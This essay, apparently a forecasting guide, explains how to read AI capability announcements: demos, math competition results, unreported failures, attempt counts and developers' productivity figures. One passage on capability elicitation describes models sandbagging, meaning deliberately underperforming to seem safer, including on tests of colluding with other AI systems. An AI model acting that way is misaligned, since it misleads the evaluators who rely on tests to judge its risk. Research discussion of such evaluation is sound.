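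CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

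The dispute is about where the idea came from. The DNA sequences exist whichever side is right, and other biologists can look them up. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is still evidence that AI agents can do a lot of expert work in a day once told where to look, but it is poor evidence that they can choose a promising place to look by themselves, the ability that would matter most for a forecast of automated science. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by publishing the agents' instructions and logs. It would be a better test if an outside team repeated the search with a model that had no access to the Copenhagen work, though the published announcement has made that harder to arrange.

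Harrison Dupré noted that credit is also in dispute for OpenAI's September result on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Forecasters should expect more of these disputes, because an announcement can exaggerate the AI's share of a correct result.

### The 2025 Olympiad and the conditions of a test

In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind each announced that a model still in development had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI has since gone far beyond school competitions, but the argument over these results is still useful for learning how to interpret a test score.

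The evidence was strong in some respects. Outsiders had written the problems, which were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions, and published the solutions for anyone to check.

The conditions were much harder to confirm. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, quoted the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Riehl also objected that AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they judge strongest, a strategy called "best-of-n". She compared this to letting several students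 work separately and hand in only the best answer.

Tao made a similar argument in posts that month. He imagined a team leader who gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the students work together, hints at promising approaches, and submits only the best solutions. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold under such rules. He wanted developers to disclose their methods before a test, and without that disclosure he was wary of comparing AI with people or one company's AI with another's.

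OpenAI said that its model had worked within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. If so, several of Tao's objections don't apply to it, but outsiders had only the company's word. The objections weaken the comparison with students much more than the claim that AI could produce the proofs. For a forecaster interested in mathematics research in 2026, the cost and the number of attempts would have been more useful than whether OpenAI's model deserved a medal, but neither company gave enough detail to work them out.

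Some entrants offered stronger proof that their answers were correct, though they worked under conditions less comparable to the students'. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five problems, and ByteDance's model solved four. The proof checker Lean could verify such answers automatically, but people had to adapt the questions to the models' language, and the models needed days for an exam that gives students nine hours.

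Six problems is also a small sample. A model that solves only 42% of such problems would still get at least five out of six right about one time in twenty. The scores therefore showed that the models could solve hard competition problems, but were consistent with a wide range of success rates.

### When the developer runs the test

OpenAI's o3 is an older example of how a developer's true figure can mislead customers. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI had funded and whose problems it could mostly see. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and measured about 10%, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025).

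The difference had several possible causes. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better tools, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems. The model itself had also changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 on its own reasoning puzzles in December, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested.

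Someone forecasting what customers could do in 2025 should have used the lower figure. The December figure was better for forecasting the private frontier, although it needed to be adjusted down somewhat because it came from the developer. An average of the two would have described neither system.

### Staged showings

Editing can hide how a model produced the results shown in a demonstration. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw in real time. Google had actually given the model still images from the footage and written prompts, as Parmy Olson reported for Bloomberg that week. In one scene, Gemini appeared to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from a few silent gestures. Google's own account of how it made the video shows that the prompt included all three hand positions together and a hint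 that it was a game. Under the video, Google disclosed that it had shortened the model's delays and answers, but it didn't disclose that the spoken conversation had never taken place.

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption that said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance. He also said that drivers had taken over during practice runs and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what the company could build, but most viewers would have understood the caption to describe what the car could already do.

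Gemini could interpret the pictures, and the car did drive the route, but the videos misrepresented speed, preparation and independence, which decide whether a product is useful. Google was selling an assistant that could discuss live video by the spring of 2025, about sixteen months after its video. Tesla began carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in June 2025, nearly nine years after its video, and it still put a safety monitor in each car. A staged demonstration can be a fair guide to what a company is trying to build, but it gives almost no information about when the product will be ready.

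### How demonstrations understate ability

The problems described so far would all lead a forecaster to expect too much of AI. Demonstrations can also make AI look weaker than it is, often because of poor elicitation.

In 2025, the unreleased models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by solving five of the six problems. A group called MathArena gave the same problems to five public models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and none produced a completely correct solution, according to Scientific American. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that Gemini 2.5 Pro could also solve five of the six when they had it write a solution, then repeatedly check for errors and revise. They gave it a general hint on two of the problems, such as to try induction, so the comparison isn't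 perfectly fair. Still, much of the unreleased models' apparent lead came from how people had used the public model.

A lead in results doesn't always come from a better model. Before estimating how many months that lead represents, a forecaster should ask whether anyone has put comparable effort into the best public model.

Safeguards cause a different kind of error. A customer who tests Fable 5 on software exploits is measuring Opus 4.8, the older model that handles such requests. If the filter works every time, more attempts or better prompts won't change that. The best evidence then comes from the restricted version, or from an evaluator with access to a copy without safeguards.

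Released models may also be cheaper versions of what the developer uses, as o3 was. If a company can sell a smaller model that satisfies most customers, it has little reason to pay to run the larger one for every request. Outside tests will then measure a model chosen to balance ability against cost.

Some abilities remain unseen because nobody has tried the right problem. Fable 5 had been on sale for almost six weeks when Alpöge announced his counterexample. If he used the same model as customers did, a commercial product was capable of disproving a famous conjecture for weeks before anyone showed this publicly. Few customers would have thought to ask it about the conjecture, and even fewer could have recognised a promising approach.

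Developers also hold back finished results. By Alpöge's account, the Riemann proof was finished late on a Sunday night, and he then had to discuss with Anthropic's leadership whether he could announce it. He announced it that Friday. The delay hardly affects a forecast, but he was eager to publish, and his result posed no obvious danger. A company with less reason to publish could wait far longer.

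### When a test can set an upper limit

A successful demonstration sets a lower limit on what a system can do. Setting an upper limit is much harder, because testers have to show that nobody could have got more out of the model than they did.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a developer might bound the risk that people will misuse its model. The developer has a test team try to misuse the model, choosing a team at least as capable as the people it is worried about. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, would probably be more skilled at this than a lone attacker. If the team fails, the attackers should fail too. The argument holds only while the model and its tools stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the test as techniques improve. It can do this for a model on its own servers, but once anyone can download the model, no team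 can stand in for every researcher who might later find a way to improve it.

The testers also need to know whether the result shows the model's full ability. A model might perform below its ability because it imitates people, avoids harmful tasks, or deliberately performs badly to seem safer (sandbagging). Further training on the task can remove these behaviours, but only if the graders can recognise a better performance. This is difficult when the best strategy isn't one a human would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse.

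A good result on some dangerous tasks does not carry over to all of them. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten such tasks, who trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model does badly on a test of colluding with other AI systems, it may be unable to collude, or it may be sandbagging on that task alone. Researchers can test their methods by training a model to hide a skill and then trying to recover it, but this works only for skills they already know the model has.

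An outsider who tests a commercial model meets few of these conditions. Outsiders usually have less computing power than the developer and limited means of retraining the model, and they can't test the most advanced private models at all. They can set a narrower limit on what customers can get from a particular model with a given set of tools and budget, but even that takes many attempts. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, its success rate is probably below 10%. But a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 30 attempts about a fifth of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100. A company that can check results automatically could therefore rely on the model for a task the outsider had concluded it couldn't do.

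Any limit that a public demonstration shows also goes out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an employee had asked Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis" and that it had failed, although it improved the bound on the zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that by October 19 an AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. The full proof followed a month later. In July, Buzzard had told Roytburg that AI couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because models tended to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. The proof that Alpöge and Claude produced took more than 250,000 pages when written out in prose.

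Buzzard may have been right in July, and the August failure was real. A newer model, more computing power or better guidance from Alpöge could each explain the change, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Ordinary progress over three months would also have added about 4 ECI points at the usual pace, or 7 at the faster one. On the S-shaped curve with the same illustrative steepness of 0.2, that would raise a 5% success rate to between 10% and 18%.

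## Correcting for failures that were not reported

A forecaster who hears that a model has solved a famous problem usually doesn't hear how many other problems it failed to solve. This selective reporting doesn't require dishonesty. Tao (2026) explained in a January 17 post that a person or company that tries an AI tool on an open problem and makes no progress has little reason to announce it, and that an announcement of failure is less likely to spread on social media than one of success. So the results that reach most people are heavily skewed towards successes.

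Tao was praising Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, who, unusually, had started to record both the successes and the failures of leading language models on open problems, including those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On the Erdős problems, Tao put the true success rate at one or two percent. More than 600 were still open, so even that rate meant roughly six to twelve solutions, mostly to the easier problems. Someone who had read only about the solutions could easily have guessed a success rate ten times too high. Models have improved a great deal since January, but people who see only the announced successes will still tend to overestimate the success rate.

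### How the number of attempts changes the evidence

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem with probability p, and its developer makes N attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The same arithmetic that makes an unreliable model useful when checking is cheap also means that one success can reveal very little about the model. Imagine that a forecaster wants to know whether a private model is strong, solving 10% of such problems, or weak, solving 0.5%. If the developer names one problem in advance, tries it once and succeeds, the strong model was 0.10/0.005 = 20 times as likely to produce that result. If the developer tries 500 problems and announces that it has solved at least one, the strong model was almost certain to produce that result,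 but the weak one had a chance of

1 − 0.995^500 = 92%.

The evidence then favours the strong model by only 1/0.92, or about 1.09 to 1. The last column of the table assumes that the two models seemed equally likely beforehand.

| Attempts | Chance that the strong model succeeds at least once | Chance that the weak model does | Odds favouring the strong model | Probability that the model is strong |
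|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 65% | 4.9% | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 39% | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 1.09 to 1 | 52% |

Ten attempts weaken the evidence only slightly, because the weak model would still rarely succeed in ten tries. The evidence becomes much weaker once N is large enough for the weak model to have a good chance of succeeding at least once, which happens at around 1/p attempts, or 200 in this case.

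The forecaster usually doesn't know N, the number of attempts. Suppose it is equally likely that the developer made one attempt or 500. The strong model then had a (10% + 100%)/2 = 55% chance of producing at least one success, and the weak model had a (0.5% + 92%)/2 = 46% chance, which gives odds of only 1.2 to 1. This is much closer to the odds for 500 attempts (1.1 to 1) than to the odds for one (20 to 1), because at least one success is far more likely in 500 attempts, so the success is a reason to suspect that there were many.

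The forecaster learns much more if the developer publishes both the number of attempts and the number of successes. In 500 attempts, the strong model would solve about 50 problems and the weak model would solve two or three, so the forecaster could easily tell them apart.

### When problems differ or attempts are related

Real problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the weak model has a 50% chance of solving each of five easy problems in a list of 500 and no chance of solving the other 495. Its average success rate is still 0.5%, but its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5^5 = 97%, a little higher than the formula gives. More importantly, every success comes from the five easy problems, so the forecaster shouldn't expect the model to do as well on the other 495, however impressive the announcement was.

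The formula errs in the opposite direction for repeated attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model always solves 10% of problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 attempts at a problem will succeed. The true chance is 10%, because retrying doesn't help on a problem the model can't solve. Most models fall between this case and the one the formula assumes, in which every problem is equally likely to be solved on each attempt, so the formula tends to overstate the benefit of retrying.

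Attempts can also be related because they share a method, a prompt or a gap in the model's knowledge. If 500 related attempts are equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the weak model's chance of at least one success falls from 92% to 22%, and a success favours the strong model by 4.5 to 1 instead of 1.09 to 1. A forecaster who treats related attempts as independent will therefore give a success too little weight.

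### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model and, unlike most such announcements, included the number of problems tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. In it, OpenAI also promises statistics on the attempted problems and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

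Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the collection four days later in *On mass-produced math*. They report that OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42%. Some of these percentages count problems and others count manuscripts, so they are easy to misread.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
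|---|---|---|
| Problems with any published result, out of those tried | 372 / 4,000 | 9.3% |
| Problems fully solved, out of those tried | about 234 / 4,000 | 5.9% |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof, out of those tried | about 156 / 4,000 | 3.9% |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof, out of those with a result | about 156 / 372 | 42% |
| Manuscripts verified in Lean, out of all manuscripts | 162 / 722 | 22% |

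The last row uses the count in Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026). The figures "22% verified" and "42% verified" are based on nearly the same number of proofs. The rates differ because there are about two manuscripts for each problem. For the same reason, dividing 722 by 4,000 would give a success rate of 18%, about twice the true one.

For most purposes 5.9% is the best single figure, because it leaves out partial results. With 4,000 problems, the sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. A bigger uncertainty is how OpenAI chose the list. Leech and colleagues call the problems major and contrast the result with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A forecaster who applied 45% to the new list would have expected 1,800 results instead of 372. The earlier list may have been easier, or OpenAI may have started with the problems it thought most promising.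 In either case, a success rate applies only to problems chosen in a similar way.

The number of attempts is uncertain too. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That describes the successful runs but doesn't rule out earlier failed runs on the same problems. If there were many, the success rate per attempt was lower than the rate per problem. A few results also took more effort. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, so three hours is a poor guide to the effort it required.

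Tao found in January that successes were concentrated among the easy problems. The October release fits that pattern less well. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems on an AI-made ranking of the most important open problems in mathematics. Even if the model tried all 500, that is a success rate of 18%, twice its rate on the full list. Important problems aren't necessarily the hardest, and they have larger literatures to draw on. Still, it would be wrong to assume that OpenAI reached 372 by collecting easy problems that nobody had bothered to solve.

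### How far anyone has checked the results

A convincing but false proof would also count as a success, so unreported failures and undetected errors both inflate the success rate. If the model wrote such a proof for one in every hundred of the roughly 3,600 problems it couldn't solve, the collection would include about 36 false proofs, nearly a tenth of the total.

Lean removes that danger for the proofs it covers, provided that the formal statements match the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. The risk of a mismatch varies by result. The formal statement of the quasi-Riemann result leaves little room for a mistake because it is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's main library. An outsider has also replicated the check.

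Human readers had to check the results for the other 216 or so problems. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Even if each of these 17 proofs concerned a different problem, they would affect under 5% of the 372 problems. Readers had had only four days to check hundreds of papers, though, so the final count of errors was likely to be higher. If they eventually rejected a tenth of the results without a Lean proof, about 22, and all of those had counted as full solutions, the success rate would fall from 5.9% to 5.3%. Errors would have to be far more common than that to change a forecast.

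Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because OpenAI hasn't released the model. They can check the answers, but they have to rely on the company for the figure of 4,000. OpenAI had some incentive to understate the number of failures, but the figure is more believable because it makes the success rate look worse than the company's earlier 45%.

### The rumour about August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, presented "a selection of ten results" from an unreleased model. Each result solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success, so forecasters have to work without that figure.

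Three weeks later, in a mathematics blog post titled *OpenAI, updated*, Persiflage (2026) passed on a rumour from San Francisco that the team had tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions. Persiflage didn't know how close the source was to OpenAI, and mentioned possible confirmation bias because the figure matched what the blogger already expected. Later, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated the story on Mastodon as a success rate of about 2%.

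That rate may be too low even if the rumour is true. OpenAI called the ten results a selection, and a commenter on the blog had heard that the company had plenty of unreleased ones. If the model had solved 40 of the 500 problems, its success rate was 8%, close to the October figure. The October model was newer and probably better. OpenAI began training it on August 28, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. But the rise from 2% in August to 9% in October doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become more than four times as good, because the two rates come from different lists and the August one is based on a rumour.

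A rumour like this deserves some weight, but it isn't reliable enough to fix N at 500. A forecaster with no information about N might have considered anything from ten to several thousand attempts plausible, and a second-hand report of 500 is a reason to put more probability in the hundreds.

### Tests that fix the list in advance

The most reliable way to prevent selective reporting is to choose the tasks before anyone knows which ones the model will solve. A group of leading mathematicians did this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own fields. The organisers had already solved the problems, at least a couple of which had been open for years.

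OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems. The Sociable, a technology news site, gave OpenAI's tally as six proofs and said mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of them. First Proof's organisers tested public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which produced confidently worded proofs of all ten problems. Experts accepted two. Counting the proofs without expert review would have given the public models a perfect score.

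Ten problems are too few to measure the gap between private and public models precisely. The private models' score of six out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%, and the public models' score of two out of ten has one of about 3% to 56%, so the ranges overlap heavily. The conditions also differed. The rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI, but OpenAI's attempt was a week-long sprint in which human experts worked alongside the models, and outsiders couldn't tell how much the experts had contributed.

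The organisers tightened the rules for the second round and used a broader range of problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part on those terms, and describes the models as useful but deeply flawed research assistants. The fixed list of problems stopped entrants from hiding their failures, but other companies could still avoid failing by not entering. Their absence is at best weak evidence that their models would have done badly, since a company might object to the rules, lack the staff, or prefer to keep its best model secret. The grade also applies only to the models that entered, in a year when models improved every few months.

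Epoch AI maintains a longer-lasting list of unsolved problems, sorted by significance on the advice of mathematicians. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the list as a kind of denominator for AI's contributions to mathematics. At the launch in July 2026, Epoch AI gave each model four runs per problem, each limited to one million output tokens. With the number of runs fixed at four, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once, and a model that solves it 0.5% of the time has a 2% chance. A success is therefore strong evidence for the higher rate over the lower one, at about 17 to 1. A failure is much weaker evidence about a private model, which may get far more computing power. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that OpenAI's average result in October took between 1 and 20 million tokens.

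Mathematics is a small part of the economy, but the Remote Labor Index applies the same idea to paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

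The index counts every project, so nobody can produce such a rise by publishing only the good deliverables. A developer can still choose which tests to mention in an announcement and which settings to use, so a forecaster should ask for the scores on tests the developer left out. The rise is also less abrupt than it looks. An S-shaped curve links ability to benchmark scores, and with the same illustrative steepness of 0.2, moving from 2.5% to 41.3% requires a gain of about 17 ECI points. The usual pace would add about 15 in that time. The steepness is a guess, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that a seventeenfold increase in a score can come from fairly steady progress. Scores that start near zero often look flat for a long time and then seem to rise suddenly.

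### Starting from the problems

Forecasters can also ignore attempts and count how many important problems anyone has solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and found in early December that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year, so the new rate was about 16 times higher than the record rate.

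Selective reporting hardly affects this count, since the 68 unsolved problems are on the list whether or not any company admits trying them. Unlike OpenAI's 5.9%, the count covers every attempt by any model, company or human mathematician, so it measures how fast the field is moving rather than any one model's success rate. The two figures are compatible, because four independent attempts per problem, each with a 9.3% chance of success, would be enough to resolve 32% of a list. Companies also put far more than the average effort into the most famous problems. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier-Stokes problem alone, according to TechSpot.

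The count also shows that AI's successes in mathematics don't consist mainly of lucky searches for counterexamples. This matters because counterexamples, like the one to the Jacobian conjecture, are often easy to check and publicise, so announcements might make AI seem better at mathematics in general than it is. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

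### When a low success rate is enough

Correcting for failures lowers the estimate of a model's reliability, but it doesn't follow that the model will have little impact. What a user pays for is a success, and the average cost of one is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

In a 2025 post, Tao gave the example of an AI tool that uses $1,000 of computing power per attempt at an Olympiad-level problem and succeeds 20% of the time. A solution then costs $5,000 on average, but anyone who saw only the successful attempts would think it cost $1,000. Tao added that the true cost could be higher if checking was expensive, or if one failure made the next more likely.

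OpenAI's August results need the same correction. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the original sentence, which gives roughly $2,000 as the total cost of finding all ten solutions, or $200 each. Willison understood the figure to be less than $2,000 for each problem. If the rumour of 500 attempts is right and the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent $100,000, or $10,000 per published solution, which is 50 times the apparent cost. Each solution still cost less than a university would spend on a few months of a mathematician's salary, and experts had made little progress on these problems in a decade.

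The October figures lead to a similar conclusion. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI tried about 17 problems for each one it fully solved, so a full solution cost perhaps $1,700 to $17,000 if failures were as expensive as successes. Failures could well have cost more, because a model can stop early if it finds a proof but may otherwise use up its whole budget. Even at several times the price, a developer could afford to try thousands of problems, and a 6% success rate would give it hundreds of solutions.

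The cost of checking answers can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the lower of Tao's January figures, and each attempt costs $10. If Lean can check the answers for almost nothing, each success costs about $1,000. If an expert has to spend a day checking each answer, at $500 a day, each success costs $51,000, nearly all of it spent on checking wrong answers.

Most freelance work is closer to the second case, because a person has to look at the design, video or report to judge whether it is good. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, a client would have had to review about 40 projects to find one that matched a professional's work, and hardly anyone would bother. At 41.3%, the number falls to between two and three. Running the agent again on the same project won't always produce a good result, since some projects may be beyond it, but clients can give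 it the kinds of work it usually does well.

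## Reading developers' reports about their own use of AI

Outsiders can only estimate how often a private model succeeds and how serious its failures are, but the developer's staff use it every day. Anthropic has published several figures on how much Claude helps its staff. The figures range from 26% to more than 45 times because they measure different things, and none directly measures how much faster Anthropic is building better models.

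A forecaster needs to distinguish researcher uplift from AI research acceleration. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output across all tasks, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try next. AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's overall progress in building better models. Acceleration is usually smaller because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster.

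| Anthropic's figure | Period | Compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the output | March 2026 | The same staff without any AI | The median employee's own estimate |
| 8 times the code | Second quarter of 2026 | 2021 to 2024 | Lines merged per engineer per day |
| Over 45 times the code | Third quarter of 2026 | 2024 | Code contributed per engineer per day |
| Over 80%, then over 90% | May and September 2026 | All code | The share written by Claude |
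| 26% | August 2026 | All AI research and development work | The share led by Claude, as rated by Claude |

The staff estimate, the eightfold figure and the 80% come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It gives the baseline for the eightfold figure as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so using 2024 alone or all four years makes little difference. The 45-fold figure and the 90% come from Anthropic's stock market filing, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界.

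Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google are hard to find. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated over 25% of the company's new code, and by spring 2025 the company was citing more than 30%. Both figures are too old to compare with Anthropic's share. For OpenAI, there is an outside estimate from Epoch AI, which studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the estimate was more than 24 hours. This is a better measure than a count of lines, and anyone can repeat it. But it relies on AI models' guesses about human working time and covers a single product, and a change merged on one day may have taken several days to write.

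### Why staff misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 employees on its research teams. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial that produced METR's evidence. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was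 allowed. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

The developers thought AI had made them 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 1/1.19 = 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. The trial is a reason to distrust self-estimates, but it doesn't justify dividing Anthropic's 4 by 1.5 to get 2.7. There's no reason to expect the same error from different people who use much better tools and answer a different question.

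These reports are hard to interpret partly because people have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. They may also confuse speed with value. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers used tools from the first half of 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

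METR considers these results only very weak evidence and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

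*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea where AI would help. But no reanalysis can recover the tasks they never submitted, and AI would probably have helped most with those. By early 2026, a randomised trial had become a poor way to measure the effect of AI on programmers, because too few of them would work without it.

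### What "four times" could mean

Anthropic first reported the fourfold figure in April 2026, with few details of the survey, in its system card for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, objected that readers couldn't tell what Anthropic meant. A fourfold gain might mean that AI helps as much as

- making every employee four times as fast at everything,
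- giving the company four times as many employees with similar skills, or
- saving staff from taking four times as long over last week's work.

Greenblatt points out that extra employees are much less useful than faster ones. An estimate of how much AI sped up last week's work can be even more misleading, because people choose different tasks once AI makes them easier. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

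Greenblatt estimated, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic about as much as making every employee 1.55 times as fast. If he came to believe the figure was 4, his median forecast for when coding will be automated would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

Anthropic later explained that the poll had asked about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway. That should exclude most work like the 800 fixes, which makes the figure more meaningful. The figure is still based on guesses, and Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

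Surveys can also mislead when they suggest that AI has little effect. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the report and judged the survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Forecasters who discount the fourfold estimate because it comes from a survey should be just as cautious about survey results that show little effect.

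### Counting code

Code counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can rise without any gain in productivity. Becker and colleagues note that AI may write longer code that does the same job, or cause developers to split their work into more pieces. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the total.

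The share of code written by AI is an even worse measure of output. If engineers write as much as before and Claude adds nine times as much, Claude's share is 90% and total output is ten times as high. The share is also 90% if Claude writes 90% of the code engineers would otherwise have typed themselves, but then output hasn't changed. In October 2025, Greenblatt, quoted in a comment at Redwood Research, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very little value.

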